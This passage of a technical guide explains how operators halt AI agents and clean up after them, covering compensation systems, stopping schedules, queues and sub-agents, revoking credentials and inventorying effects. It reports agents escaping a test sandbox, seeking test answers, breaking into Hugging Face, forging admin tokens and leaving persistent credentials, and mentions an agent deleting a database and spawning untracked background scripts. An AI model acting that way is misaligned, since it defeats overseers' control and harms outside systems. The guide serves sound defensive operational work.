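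This is strong evidence that file changes can be undone on a machine the deployer controls, but it involved no outside provider that might refuse a request. Cordon's design includes rules for a crash, most of which would also suit a halt. A transaction that is ready but has not started executing can abort automatically. If a command was partway through, a person has to review it, because the program can't prove how far the command got. Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Chen and colleagues report no experiments on these rules.

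### Systems that compensate afterwards

*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applies the saga to agents and pairs every operation with a compensation. A model writes a plan, a person approves it, and the model turns it into code. If an operation fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order. The model also has to identify the right compensations and supply their inputs, which gives it several chances to make a mistake. An unexpected failure can send the whole system back to planning.

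Perera and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company WSO2, built Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) to avoid this. RAC intercepts each tool call and records it in a persistent log. It finds the compensating action in the developer's settings or in the tool's own description, which can pair "book_flight" with "cancel_flight", and queries a model only if neither specifies one. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If these steps fail, it rolls back everything in the log, compensating dependent calls before the calls they relied on.

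The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a standard LangGraph agent, with and without recovery instructions in its prompt. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three columns in the table show success rates on τ²-bench. The others show successful runs on three problems the researchers added, whose prompts do not mention the failures. A machine breaks down temporarily in one and permanently in another. In the third, a group booking, the agent tries to book three flights, but the last booking always fails, so it has to cancel the first two.

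| System | Airline | Retail | Telecoms | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Group booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph agent | 82% | 90% | 45% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| With recovery instructions | 82% | 91% | Not reported | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 97% | 98% | 100% | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| RAC | 97% | 100% | 99% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC and SagaLLM perform about equally well on τ²-bench. RAC was faster on the airline and retail tasks but slower on the telecom tasks, where it took 58 seconds and SagaLLM took 32. RAC looks better on the problems the researchers added. When they removed SagaLLM's limits on the permanent breakdown, SagaLLM replanned ten times, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up. But the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to get it to run, and three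 runs per problem is very few.

The group booking is the closest of these tasks to a real clean-up. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with the small Gemini model, but with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, RAC and every other system failed all three. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucination and say that firm conclusions will need more results. The stronger model still needed prepared compensations, but RAC's did not make up for the model's errors.

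RAC was built for tool failures and tested only on those. An operator who wanted to use it after a halt would have to change some of its behaviour. Retrying a failed call or looking for an alternative is reasonable after a fault, but after a halt it would continue the task the operator wanted to stop. The halt should therefore trigger the rollback directly. The published algorithm also ends the rollback at the first compensation that fails. In the tracking page example, an error while deleting the copying job would leave the firewall open and the server running.

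RAC also treats a tool without a compensation as having no side effects. The developers chose this because a harmless action such as printing text has no opposite, and raising an error each time would be a nuisance. As a result, RAC handles sending an email much like printing text. If each call had a label, the program could distinguish the two and put the email on a list for staff.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to keep an agent's failed attempts from spoiling its later work. The paper's data-analysis agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If the check fails, the agent discards that cycle's changes and tries again, up to twice. On the 104 tasks of KramaBench, a data-science benchmark, it scored 74.6% with the Qwen3.5 model, compared with 64.0% for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using the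 same model. With GLM-5.2 the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and each task cost about five times as much.

In one group of tasks, letting failed attempts stay in the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. So discarding bad work early is useful even when nobody halts the agent. However, the scores measure only correct answers, and the experiments did not involve a halt or effects on outside systems.

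### Testing recovery after a halt

After an ordinary fault, the harness is still running, so it can receive the error and start the compensations. A halt may end the harness itself, possibly between two calls, when nothing has failed. Code like Temporal's example starts compensating when a step fails, so a halt between steps might never trigger it. A halt may also remove the credentials that the compensations need. Good results after injected faults are therefore only weak evidence that compensation will work after a halt.

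*UndoBench* comes somewhat closer. All 12 of its final workflows fail after the tool has made its change but before the agent receives confirmation, and a halt can easily come at the same moment. Benchmarks that run live systems could also include halts. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents that keep cloud services running. STRATUS, a system of several cooperating agents, does the same kind of work. Such agents do much the same job as the shop's agent, so halting one halfway through a repair would be a realistic test.

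A deployer can test its compensation without waiting for a benchmark. On a copy of its systems, it can give the agent a known task, kill the harness at a random moment, disable the agent's credentials and start the recovery program from the log. Staff then compare the remaining side effects with the providers' own records. In some runs, they should kill the harness after the provider acts but before the log records confirmation. In others, they should also kill and restart the recovery program, which soon exposes any compensation that is not idempotent.

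Testing a recovery program will take a fair number of runs, because one that leaves something behind one time in ten would still pass twenty runs in a row about 12% of the time.

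## Stopping queued, scheduled and half-finished work

Prepared compensations achieve little while something is still producing new effects. If the shop's recovery program deletes a server at 14:02 and one of the agent's jobs rents another at 14:05, staff are back where they started. They therefore have to stop whatever the agent set going, normally in this order:

1. Block new tasks, including automatic restarts.
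2. Suspend schedules.
3. Hold queues.
4. Stop sub-agents and child processes.
5. Settle in-flight operations by finding out how each one ended.

The order matters because stopped programs tend to restart. If staff kill a job before suspending its schedule, the schedule will start it again. But someone working alone should first deal with whatever is causing losses fastest. At the shop, that is the queue, since the nightly job won't run for hours.

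### Blocking new tasks

Reliability features can restart a halted agent's work. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends switching to another model when the first is unavailable, and from a group of agents to a single one when they fail to coordinate. This is useful in an outage, but if an operator cuts off a model to halt an agent, the harness may continue with another model. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* adds that copies of a program may restart elsewhere and traffic may move to another region. Staff should switch off these features before they stop anything else.

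Alerts can start agents too. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a monitoring tool starts a new session to investigate and draft a fix whenever errors pass a threshold. Halting the shop's agent might cause enough errors to start a second agent a few minutes later.

### Schedules

Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix and Linux machines, starts commands at the times listed in a file, whether or not the person or agent that added them still exists. Deleting a command's line from the file prevents future runs but does not stop a run that has already begun.

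Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, has the same limitation. Its CronJobs create new Jobs on a schedule, and each Job starts one or more programs. Suspending a CronJob does not affect Jobs it has already started (Kubernetes, *CronJob*). Staff have to suspend those Jobs separately, which ends their running programs (Kubernetes, 2021).

Resuming a suspended schedule can also cause trouble. If a CronJob has no deadline for late starts, Kubernetes immediately starts the runs it missed during the suspension. A nightly job that staff resume at noon would then run right away, while customers are using the site. Setting a short deadline before resuming avoids this.

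When staff don't yet know which schedules the agent created, they can suspend them all. Platform9's *How to Suspend All Kubernetes CronJobs* gives a single command for this. The command would also stop the shop's backups, so somebody has to run those by hand. Staff should first save a list of the CronJobs that were already suspended, or they may later restart one that a colleague turned off for good reason.

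Agent products now include schedulers that the agent itself can often use. In Codex, a user can ask the agent to create or change an automation, a saved prompt that runs on a schedule. OpenAI's *Automations* describes these runs as unattended, and they proceed without asking for approval if company policy allows it. Automations tied to a project need the Codex app to be running, so closing the app keeps them from running until someone reopens it.

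Claude Code's cloud tasks keep running after the user's laptop is closed, because they normally run on Anthropic's servers. Each task has an on/off switch, and on team and enterprise plans an owner can turn off scheduled tasks for everyone. The company-wide setting is better in an emergency, because tasks belong to individual accounts and aren't shared with colleagues. In either case, staff should check each task's history for a run that had already started. Disconnecting GitHub, which hosts the code, is a poor substitute, because the task skips its runs but resumes automatically if someone reconnects the account within 72 hours.

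Claude Code can also repeat a prompt inside a session on the user's own machine. Closing the session stops these loops unless the session has been moved to the background. According to Anthropic, the usual ways of leaving a background session, including the /exit command, only disconnect the user, while /stop ends the session. A loop with a fixed interval can also restart when someone resumes a closed session, but it expires seven days after it was created. An environment setting disables the scheduler that runs these loops.

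### Pipelines, automatic merges and webhooks

A build and deployment pipeline automatically tests new code and puts it into use. If the shop's agent had merged a change at 13:59 and the tests took 12 minutes, the code would have gone live at 14:11, after the halt. Staff can cancel the run and require a person's approval before any further deployment. Cancelling mid-deployment may leave some servers on the new code and others on the old. The change also stays in the main copy of the code, so a colleague who deploys an unrelated fix the next morning will deploy the agent's change with it.

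With automatic merging, the code host accepts a proposed change as soon as it passes its tests and reviews. An agent may leave such a proposal open, and a reviewer who hasn't heard about the halt may approve it days later. Staff can turn off automatic merging on each of the agent's proposals or temporarily block all merges to the main branch. Neither step removes the proposals, which someone could still merge by hand once the block ends.

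A webhook is a message that one service sends to another when something happens, such as someone proposing a code change. Claude Code can start a new session for every matching event on GitHub, so two updates to one proposal start two sessions. Clean-up can therefore start an agent too, because a task that reviews every new proposal will also start work on one that staff open to reverse the bad code.

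Staff can disable a webhook at the sender or make the receiver reject its messages. Rejecting them may only postpone the work, because some senders retry for hours or days and deliver the backlog once the receiver accepts messages again. If the sender drops the events instead, staff have to identify them and process them by hand.

### The shop's queue

A message queue holds requests from one program until another program, called a worker, can carry them out. In Amazon's queue service, SQS, a message stays in the queue after a worker takes it. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* explains that the message is hidden from other workers for a set time, 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most, and that the worker has to delete it after finishing the task. If the worker stops before deleting it, the message becomes visible again when the time runs out, and another worker can take it. This prevents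 a crash from losing work, but it also means that killing one worker doesn't cancel its task. To keep queued tasks from running, staff have to stop every program that reads from the queue.

The shop's 400 messages go out at 20 a minute, so the last would be sent at 14:20. If staff hold the queue at 14:05, 100 messages have gone and 300 remain. They should do this before they know whether the messages are harmful. In September 2026, OpenAI told members of Congress that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert about a misbehaving model (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). If the shop took as long to verify its own alert, the queue would be empty ten minutes before anyone reached a decision. An unnecessary hold would delay some messages by half an hour.

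Emptying the queue would be quicker than sorting it, but could do more damage than the agent did. Suppose the agent wrote 90 of the 300 remaining messages, and the other 210 are paid customer orders from the shop's website. Deleting everything would stop the agent's messages but also lose the orders. Unless the orders are also recorded elsewhere, the shop would learn of the loss when customers asked where their parcels were.

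Staff should instead copy the messages to a safe place, remove the agent's and release the rest, which takes another ten and a half minutes at the normal rate. Sorting is easy if each message records which program wrote it. If the agent and the website share an account, someone may have to read all 300. A genuine order can also depend on a database row that the agent altered. Releasing the order before someone corrects that row could charge a customer the wrong price.

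The first count will miss some messages, because SQS hides a message that a worker has received but not deleted until a timeout passes. A worker may have sent an email at 14:05 and stopped before deleting the queue message that triggered it. That message reappears after the timeout, and releasing the queue would send the email again. Staff should wait for the timeout before counting, then compare the queue with the mail log. They should also check the dead-letter queue, if there is one, where SQS puts messages that have failed several times.

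Putting messages back can also create duplicates. One type of SQS queue detects repeats, but only within five minutes, according to AWS's *Outage recovery scenarios in Amazon SQS*. If staff spend an hour sorting messages before resending them, the queue would treat them all as new.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Sub-agents often work independently of the agent that started them. In Claude Code, most sub-agents start in the background by default, and one can leave a command running after its turn ends. The user can list everything running in the background of a session and stop each item. Docker's agent software has similar tools, and staff need a background task's ID to cancel it. Staff should save the list of background work before closing the parent session, since it may be the only convenient record of what the agent delegated.

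CoderClaw, a smaller product, automatically stops the children when a user stops their parent. This is the better default, because someone dealing with an incident can easily miss one item in a list. But an automatic stop affects only what the product itself started.

A parent agent has to stop before its sub-agents, because if it is still running, it may treat the loss of a sub-agent as a fault and start a replacement.

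### Immediate and orderly stops

On Unix and Linux systems, an operator can stop a program with either of two signals. SIGTERM is a request to exit, and the program can finish its current step and save its records first, or ignore the signal. SIGKILL ends the program immediately, before it can do anything else. According to its *Pod Lifecycle* documentation, Kubernetes sends SIGTERM, waits 30 seconds by default, and then sends SIGKILL to any process still running. SIGTERM goes only to the main process in each container (the closed environment in which a program runs), so child processes may keep running until Kubernetes sends SIGKILL.

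A half-applied infrastructure change shows the difference. Suppose the shop's agent has started a tool that rents a new server, records its ID in a file, sends customers to the new server and deletes the old one. The tool locks the file while it runs so that nobody else can make changes.

If SIGKILL arrives just after the provider has started the new server, the file has no record of it, so the next run will probably rent another while the shop keeps paying for the first. The lock may also remain, and staff must check that nothing is still running before they remove it. With SIGTERM, a well-written tool records the server, releases the lock and exits. The change is still unfinished, but the file is correct, so staff can safely finish or reverse it.

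An orderly stop is riskier when staff suspect the agent itself. An agent with powerful access can do a lot of damage in thirty seconds, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine. An orderly stop also lets the agent finish its current step, even if that step is deleting the orders database.

The "force" option in Kubernetes can be less reliable than an ordinary stop. It removes the program from the system's records without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended, and Kubernetes warns that the program may keep running indefinitely. Staff would then no longer see the program listed, even though it was still working. With a grace period of one second, the stop is nearly as fast and Kubernetes still waits for confirmation.

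*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a guide OpenAI published in 2023, proposed that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown of an agent and all its sub-agents. In one example, an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations when somebody stops it. The guide suggested launching a script beforehand that would tell the two invitees the meeting may not happen. It acknowledged that such fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that some might need their own agent.

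The guide also noted that stopping an agent can do more harm than good, for instance if it is malfunctioning but still helping in a life-threatening emergency. Staff may then prefer to block one category of action, such as payments, and allow the rest. Another of the guide's principles is that an agent should not be able to tamper with its own shutdown.

| Situation | Better stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
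| The agent misunderstood its task, and the current step is harmless | Orderly | Accurate records make the repair easier |
| The current step is doing the damage | Immediate | Completing it would add to the loss |
| An attacker may be directing the agent | Immediate, after blocking its network access | It could use the grace period to do more harm |
| People depend on the task, such as the repair of a failed payment system | Orderly, once a person or standby has taken over | A sudden stop may do more harm than the agent |

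If staff can't tell which case they are in, they should probably choose the immediate stop. Correcting an inaccurate record may take hours, but some actions can't be undone.

Operators can often cut off the model and stop only the harness in an orderly way. The harness rejects any further tool calls, lets the current one finish, writes its log and exits, all without a decision from the agent. This isn't safe if the agent could edit the harness's code or settings, or if the current call is the harmful one.

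### Refusing late commands with fencing tokens

Commands can arrive late after either kind of stop. A worker may have sent a request at 13:59 that a slow network delivers at 14:02, or it may be running on a machine that staff can't reach. A fencing token lets the receiving system refuse such a command. A coordinating service gives each worker a number when it takes over a task, always higher than the one before, and the worker attaches this number to every command. The receiving system stores the highest number it has seen, *m*, and accepts a command with number *n* only if

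*n* ≥ *m*

After accepting the command, it sets *m* to *n*.

For example, the shop's agent holds number 33 for updating prices. When staff take over at 14:00, the coordinating service gives them 34. The database will refuse the agent's delayed update, numbered 33, only after it has received a command numbered 34, so staff should immediately send a harmless one. The service must also stop giving numbers to the agent, which could otherwise get 35 and have its updates accepted again.

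Fencing tokens also help with queues whose timeout is too short. In an example from AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS*, a task takes 10 seconds but the message reappears after 2, so a second worker receives it while the first is still working on it. If the second delivery came with a higher-numbered token, the database could reject the first worker's late result.

Fencing works only if the receiving system checks the number. The shop can build the check into its own database but not into a bank or a supplier's mailbox. Revoking the agent's credentials blocks late commands more broadly. Fencing is most useful when the agent shares an account with programs that must keep their access.

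### Settling in-flight operations

Staff should look up every operation that the log shows as started but the provider's records don't show as finished. If a payment is still pending, they can try to cancel it. If it has gone through, they add it to the list of actions that need compensation.

If the provider has no record of the request, the request may still be on its way. Staff should check again after the longest expected delay, and treat it as never sent only if there is still no record.

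## Revoking the agent's credentials and those it issued

A system that accepts a credential does not check whether the agent that received it is still running. The shop agent's session token therefore works until 23:00, nine hours after the halt, and the access key the agent created works even longer unless someone revokes it.

### How each kind of credential ends

The type of credential affects how staff revoke it and how long access can last after they try. The table lists typical times, but providers may set different ones.

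| Credential | How staff revoke it | If nobody does | What can survive revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Deactivate it with the provider | Usually works indefinitely | On some systems, sessions opened with the key |
| Self-contained signed token | Add it to a list of cancelled tokens | Works until it expires | The token itself, on any system that does not check the list |
| OAuth refresh token | Cancel it with the service that issued it | Works for weeks, months or indefinitely | The current access token, often for up to an hour |
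| Cloud role session | Deny all sessions that began before a chosen time | At AWS, works for up to 12 hours | A session under a second role |
| SSH key | Delete it from every server that accepts it | Usually works indefinitely | Logins that are already open |
| Signing key | Replace it and make every system reject the old one | Usually works indefinitely | Accounts and keys that someone created with forged tokens |

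An API key is a long random string that the provider looks up whenever a program presents it, so deactivating the key usually takes effect within seconds or minutes. Deleting the agent's copy does not deactivate the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes how some organisations closed off servers that had exposed credentials to the internet, but several of the credentials still worked afterwards.

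A self-contained signed token contains its holder's identity, permissions and expiry time, followed by a signature that the issuer computed with a private key. The receiving system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the issuer can't revoke a token unless every receiving system also checks a list of revoked tokens.

OAuth is the standard used when a screen asks a user to give an app access to their account. The app receives an access token that lasts perhaps an hour and a refresh token that it can exchange for a new access token. Staff should cancel the refresh token, because if they cancel only the access token, the agent's software can get another within seconds.

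An SSH key lets a program log in to a server, which keeps a file of the keys it accepts for each user account. Staff have to remove the agent's key from all these files and then close any open logins. Each key's label is free text, so the agent may have added a key labeled with a staff member's name.

A signing key is the private key used to sign tokens. Anyone who has it can create a token for any user, with any expiry date, and the issuer will have no record of the token. Cancelling these tokens one at a time won't stop the holder, who can always make more. Replacing the key works, but it also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old one.

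### Cloud role sessions

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. On AWS, a session under a role lasts one hour by default and 12 hours at most. AWS gives the example of an employee who starts a 12-hour session at 8 am. If his employer cancels his central login at 9 am, he can still use AWS until 8 pm.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that ends such sessions early. Pressing it adds a rule to the role that denies everything to sessions that began before the press or within about 30 seconds after it, which allows time for the rule to spread. Later sessions are unaffected. If the shop's staff press the button at 14:00 and the agent's software can still request the role, it can start a new working session at 14:01. The staff should therefore remove the agent's permission to take on the role before they press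 the button.

The rule also cuts off everyone else who is using the role, and it does not affect long-term access keys. If other programs share the role, staff can instead block just the agent's session by name. If the agent used that role to take on a second one under a different session name, this block could miss the second session. AWS has a "source identity" field that stays the same through such changes, but somebody has to set it before the agent runs. Netskope, a security company, says AWS offers no easy way to list the temporary tokens it has issued, so staff have to trace them through logs.

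### The order of revocation

Before revoking the agent's credentials, staff should copy the logs to a place the agent can't reach, because on some systems deleting an account also deletes the record of what it did. This should take only a few minutes, but if someone is using the agent's access to do damage, staff should revoke it immediately. Deactivating a credential is usually better than deleting it, since it stops access and keeps the record.

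The next step is to revoke the agent's own access, including its role, session token, OAuth grants and SSH keys. This should not affect the recovery program, because it has its own credentials.

Staff then revoke the credentials the agent created. Other programs rarely depend on these, so staff can usually deactivate them at once. The shop's new access key may be an exception, because the code deployed at 13:20 may use it. If deactivating the key takes the website down, staff can reactivate it while they prepare a replacement, provided they accept the risk. They must also check whether anyone used the key to create further credentials, and repeat the check for each one they find.

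Credentials that the agent read also need revoking, even if it had no reason to read them. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its token in an unrelated file. Reading confidential data is normally irreversible, but passwords and keys are a partial exception because staff can make them useless even if they can't be sure of removing them from every copy of the agent's conversation.

Replacing a secret that other programs share is the slow part. Suppose the agent read the password to the orders database, and the website, warehouse and accounting programs use the same password. Changing it immediately would stop all three. Staff can instead create a second database account, move the programs to it one at a time, and disable the old account once all three have moved. The old password still works during the changeover, so the database should accept it only from the three machines that need it.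 If someone is already misusing the password, staff should change it immediately and accept the outage.

Companies often put this work off. According to GitGuardian, replacing a credential may break something unexpected because people copy credentials into build systems, code repositories and ready-made program images, and share them with other teams and vendors. A survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 92% of organisations fail to replace machine credentials every 90 days for fear of breaking service accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

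Finally, staff should try each old credential with a harmless request, such as listing files, and confirm that the system refuses it. They should do this from a machine that can still reach the system, since a blocked network would also make the request fail. A second test an hour later will catch servers that were working from an outdated list. Staff need to keep a secure copy of each old credential for these tests. If the logs later show a refused request that staff did not send, some program is still trying to use the credential.

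### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

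OpenAI's August technical report also describes the credentials the agents left inside the company. Many concerned Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages to the test environment. On 5 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, staff found that agents had created an unauthorised user on Artifactory. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running the next day. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for it that were valid for a year, and on 13 July they stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens.

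On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found signing-key material that the earlier activity had left behind. The material was in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The agents used it to create a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program hidden on the server because they could create new credentials at will.

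Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but anyone who still had the signing key could have forged another administrator token. Staff began rebuilding the compromised systems and later removed Artifactory from the research environment, so that it would no longer accept tokens there. OpenAI does not say whether it also replaced the key.

OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft when the later agents used the key, so this was not a failed clean-up after a halt. But a deployer that halts one agent and starts another on the same systems could have the same problem, because the second agent needs only access to the files the first one left, even if it has no other connection to the first.

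The later agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. If each took ten minutes to replace, one person would need about 160 hours. Some of the credentials involved in the incident belonged to other companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. They alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

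### Forgotten agents and old secrets

The non-profit OWASP publishes a list of common security risks for non-human identities, which are the accounts and keys that programs use. The 2025 list ranks "improper offboarding" first, according to Astrix's *OWASP NHI Top 10*. Improper offboarding means failing to deactivate identities that are no longer needed.

Two vendor studies suggest this is common. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% had keys or tokens written into their settings that never expired. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 180-day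 figure is better evidence of neglect than the 60-day figure.

GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% did a year later, so fewer than one in ten of those working in January 2025 stopped working during the year. Credentials found more recently were more likely to still work, and 77% of those from 2025 did.

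Both companies sell products for the problem they measured, and neither studied deliberately halted agents. GitGuardian's sample consists of leaked credentials, whose owners may not know about the leak, whereas a company that has just halted an agent knows it has credentials to revoke. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to assume that someone will revoke them.

### Short-lived credentials and their cost

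A credential that expires soon limits the harm if staff fail to revoke it. GitGuardian recommends giving each automated program credentials that cover a single task and expire when it ends. The drawback is that the program then depends on the service that issues new credentials.

Suppose each agent gets a new token when the old one expires, and a halt comes at a random moment and prevents further renewals. If tokens last for a time *L*, the agent's token will work for another *L*/2 on average. Now suppose the service that issues tokens fails for a time *D*. If the agents' renewals are evenly spread, the share of agents that lose access during the outage is

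min(1, *D*/*L*)

| Token lifetime | Average access left after a halt | Agents that lose access in a 30-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | All |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | Half |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | About 4% |

If agents renew one-hour tokens after 30 minutes, they always have at least 30 minutes left, so the outage affects none of them. Renewing early raises the average access left after a halt to 45 minutes, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

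Expiring credentials can also cause outages when nobody tracks them. 1Password, which sells password and credential software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), one respondent describes a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential that nobody knew about. The cause took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no logs for non-human accounts. Of the developers surveyed, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended, perhaps to avoid such outages.

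If each agent has its own credentials, staff can revoke them without disrupting other programs and can more easily tell which agent did what. OpenAI had given many test workloads the same Artifactory credential, and stopped issuing it to new workloads after the July outage. Separate credentials do give staff more accounts to set up and eventually remove.

For an agent that can change production systems, separate credentials that last about an hour are probably worth the trouble. A longer-lived key may be acceptable for an agent that only reads public data, if the key has a named owner and an end date. But a shorter lifetime for the shop agent's token would not have affected the access key the agent created. The simplest protection is to deny agents permission to create long-lived credentials.

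## Finding what the agent changed and checking the clean-up

Staff can revoke a key or cancel a job only if they know it exists, so they need an inventory of the agent's effects, built from records that people and programs keep for other reasons. For each effect, staff should list the system it is in, when the agent caused it, the evidence for it and whether it is still active.

Staff also have to decide how far back to look. An executive quoted by IT Brew recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity before retiring an agent, which suits a planned retirement. When staff have halted an agent for behaving oddly, they may not know when the trouble began, so it is safer to go back to the agent's first day.

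### Where to look

| Record | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness's tool log | Each call the harness executed, with its arguments | What launched programs did afterwards |
| Cloud audit log | Servers, keys and rules created through the provider | Work inside a server, often file reads, and anything older than the log |
| Repository history | Code changes that reached the repository | Unsaved work, erased branches and settings such as webhooks |
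| Resource tags | Anything the harness labelled as the agent's | Anything created outside the harness |
| Billing records | Anything that costs money, even in a forgotten region | Free items such as keys and firewall rules, and the last few hours |
| Scan of live systems | What exists now, whoever made it | Sent emails, deleted data and systems that nobody scans |

The tool log is the best place to start because the arguments it records include details such as an email's recipient. Its main gap is the work of programs that the agent launched. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that answered a user's request by starting two endlessly looping background scripts, a monitor and an updater, and announced "Setup Complete!" A tool log would show the commands that started the scripts but none of the changes the scripts made later.

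Some harnesses list the background tasks they track. The one described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) shows each task's process number, status and running time. But *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that there is no single registry of long-running processes, so staff should also list the processes on each machine.

By default, AWS's audit log keeps only 90 days of administrative actions and omits reads of stored files. It may show that the agent rented a server but not which customer files it opened. In a Git repository, whoever makes a change can enter any author name, so staff should check the code host's own records to see which account uploaded it.

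### Shared accounts and self-written logs

Most of these records name an account, but it may not be the agent's own. When an agent uses a person's credential, every later log names that person, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity software company, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

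Suppose the shop's agent had worked under an engineer's account. Staff could try to separate her actions from the agent's by time, network address and the software that sent each request. This would fail if the agent ran on her laptop while she was working. She would then have to go through the remaining entries herself and add any she didn't recognise to the inventory. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent, so that each log entry shows who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. But somebody has to set these up before the agent runs.

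Another weakness of the tool log is that the agent's own software writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent log with valid signatures shows three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the fourth email.

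Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 missing or false entries in a harness's log. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, caught none of them, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. A hash chain can reveal later edits to the log, but not entries the harness never wrote. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security executive advises sending the agent's calls through a monitored gateway, which would give staff an outside log.

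Staff should compare the tool log with the provider's log and look for entries that appear in only one of them. An entry missing from the provider's log may mean that the call failed. One missing from the tool log may be a colleague's work or an effect that the harness never recorded.

### Servers outside the infrastructure record

Many companies describe their servers, disks and addresses in files. A tool such as Terraform creates what the files describe and keeps a list of what it created. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes prototype agents that manage cloud resources by writing such files, running commands or clicking through the provider's web console. A server that an agent starts with a command isn't added to the tool's list. The tool normally checks only the resources on its list, so it may miss the server and report that everything matches the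 files.

Depending on the settings, deleting a server may also leave behind its disk or a reserved public address. Both usually continue to cost money.

*Sandman* (2026) counted the pods left over after a stress test of Sandman, a system that creates and removes the closed environments in which agents train. Each environment runs in a Kubernetes pod (one or more containers that run together). Job logs and audit records showed 13,516 pods, of which the managing program deleted 7,612, leaving 5,904 when the job ended. Up to 1,723 of these may have been in legitimate use, so at least 4,181 were surplus. When a request to create a pod was cancelled, the program skipped its usual clean-up and requested duplicates. A halt could interrupt requests in the same way. The counts do not identify the surplus pods, so they could not have been used as a list for deletion.

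To find the owner of an unexplained server, staff can search the audit log for the server's ID. The entry for its creation records an account and usually a session, which they can match to the tool log. If that entry has expired, they can check the server's tags, its startup script, the login keys installed on it and the machines that connect to it. SANS suggests practising this by picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

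Staff who delete a server on suspicion because nobody claims it repeat the PocketOS agent's mistake. The server may run a job that its owner needs only at the end of the month, or a colleague may have moved work onto it.

Giving the job to another agent doesn't remove this risk. *RepoClean* (2026) tested how well coding agents remove obsolete code. In one task, the Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still needed and wrote a test to confirm it was gone. Kimi's test passed, but a separate test that had passed before the clean-up failed.

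A safer approach is to copy the disk, stop the server and wait to see whether anyone needs it. Staff can usually restart a stopped server, although they lose the contents of its memory and its public address may change. The shop's six servers would cost $12,960 if left running for 30 days. Stopping them on the first afternoon avoids nearly all of that cost, and staff then pay only for storage and any reserved addresses while they wait a month for an owner to come forward.

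### Estimating what is still missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Staff can use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many effects they haven't found.

Suppose that in a larger clean-up than the shop's, a log review finds 40 effects, a separate scan finds 30, and 24 appear in both. Staff have then found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different effects. The log review found 24 of the scan's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the effects, the total number *N* is

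*N* = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

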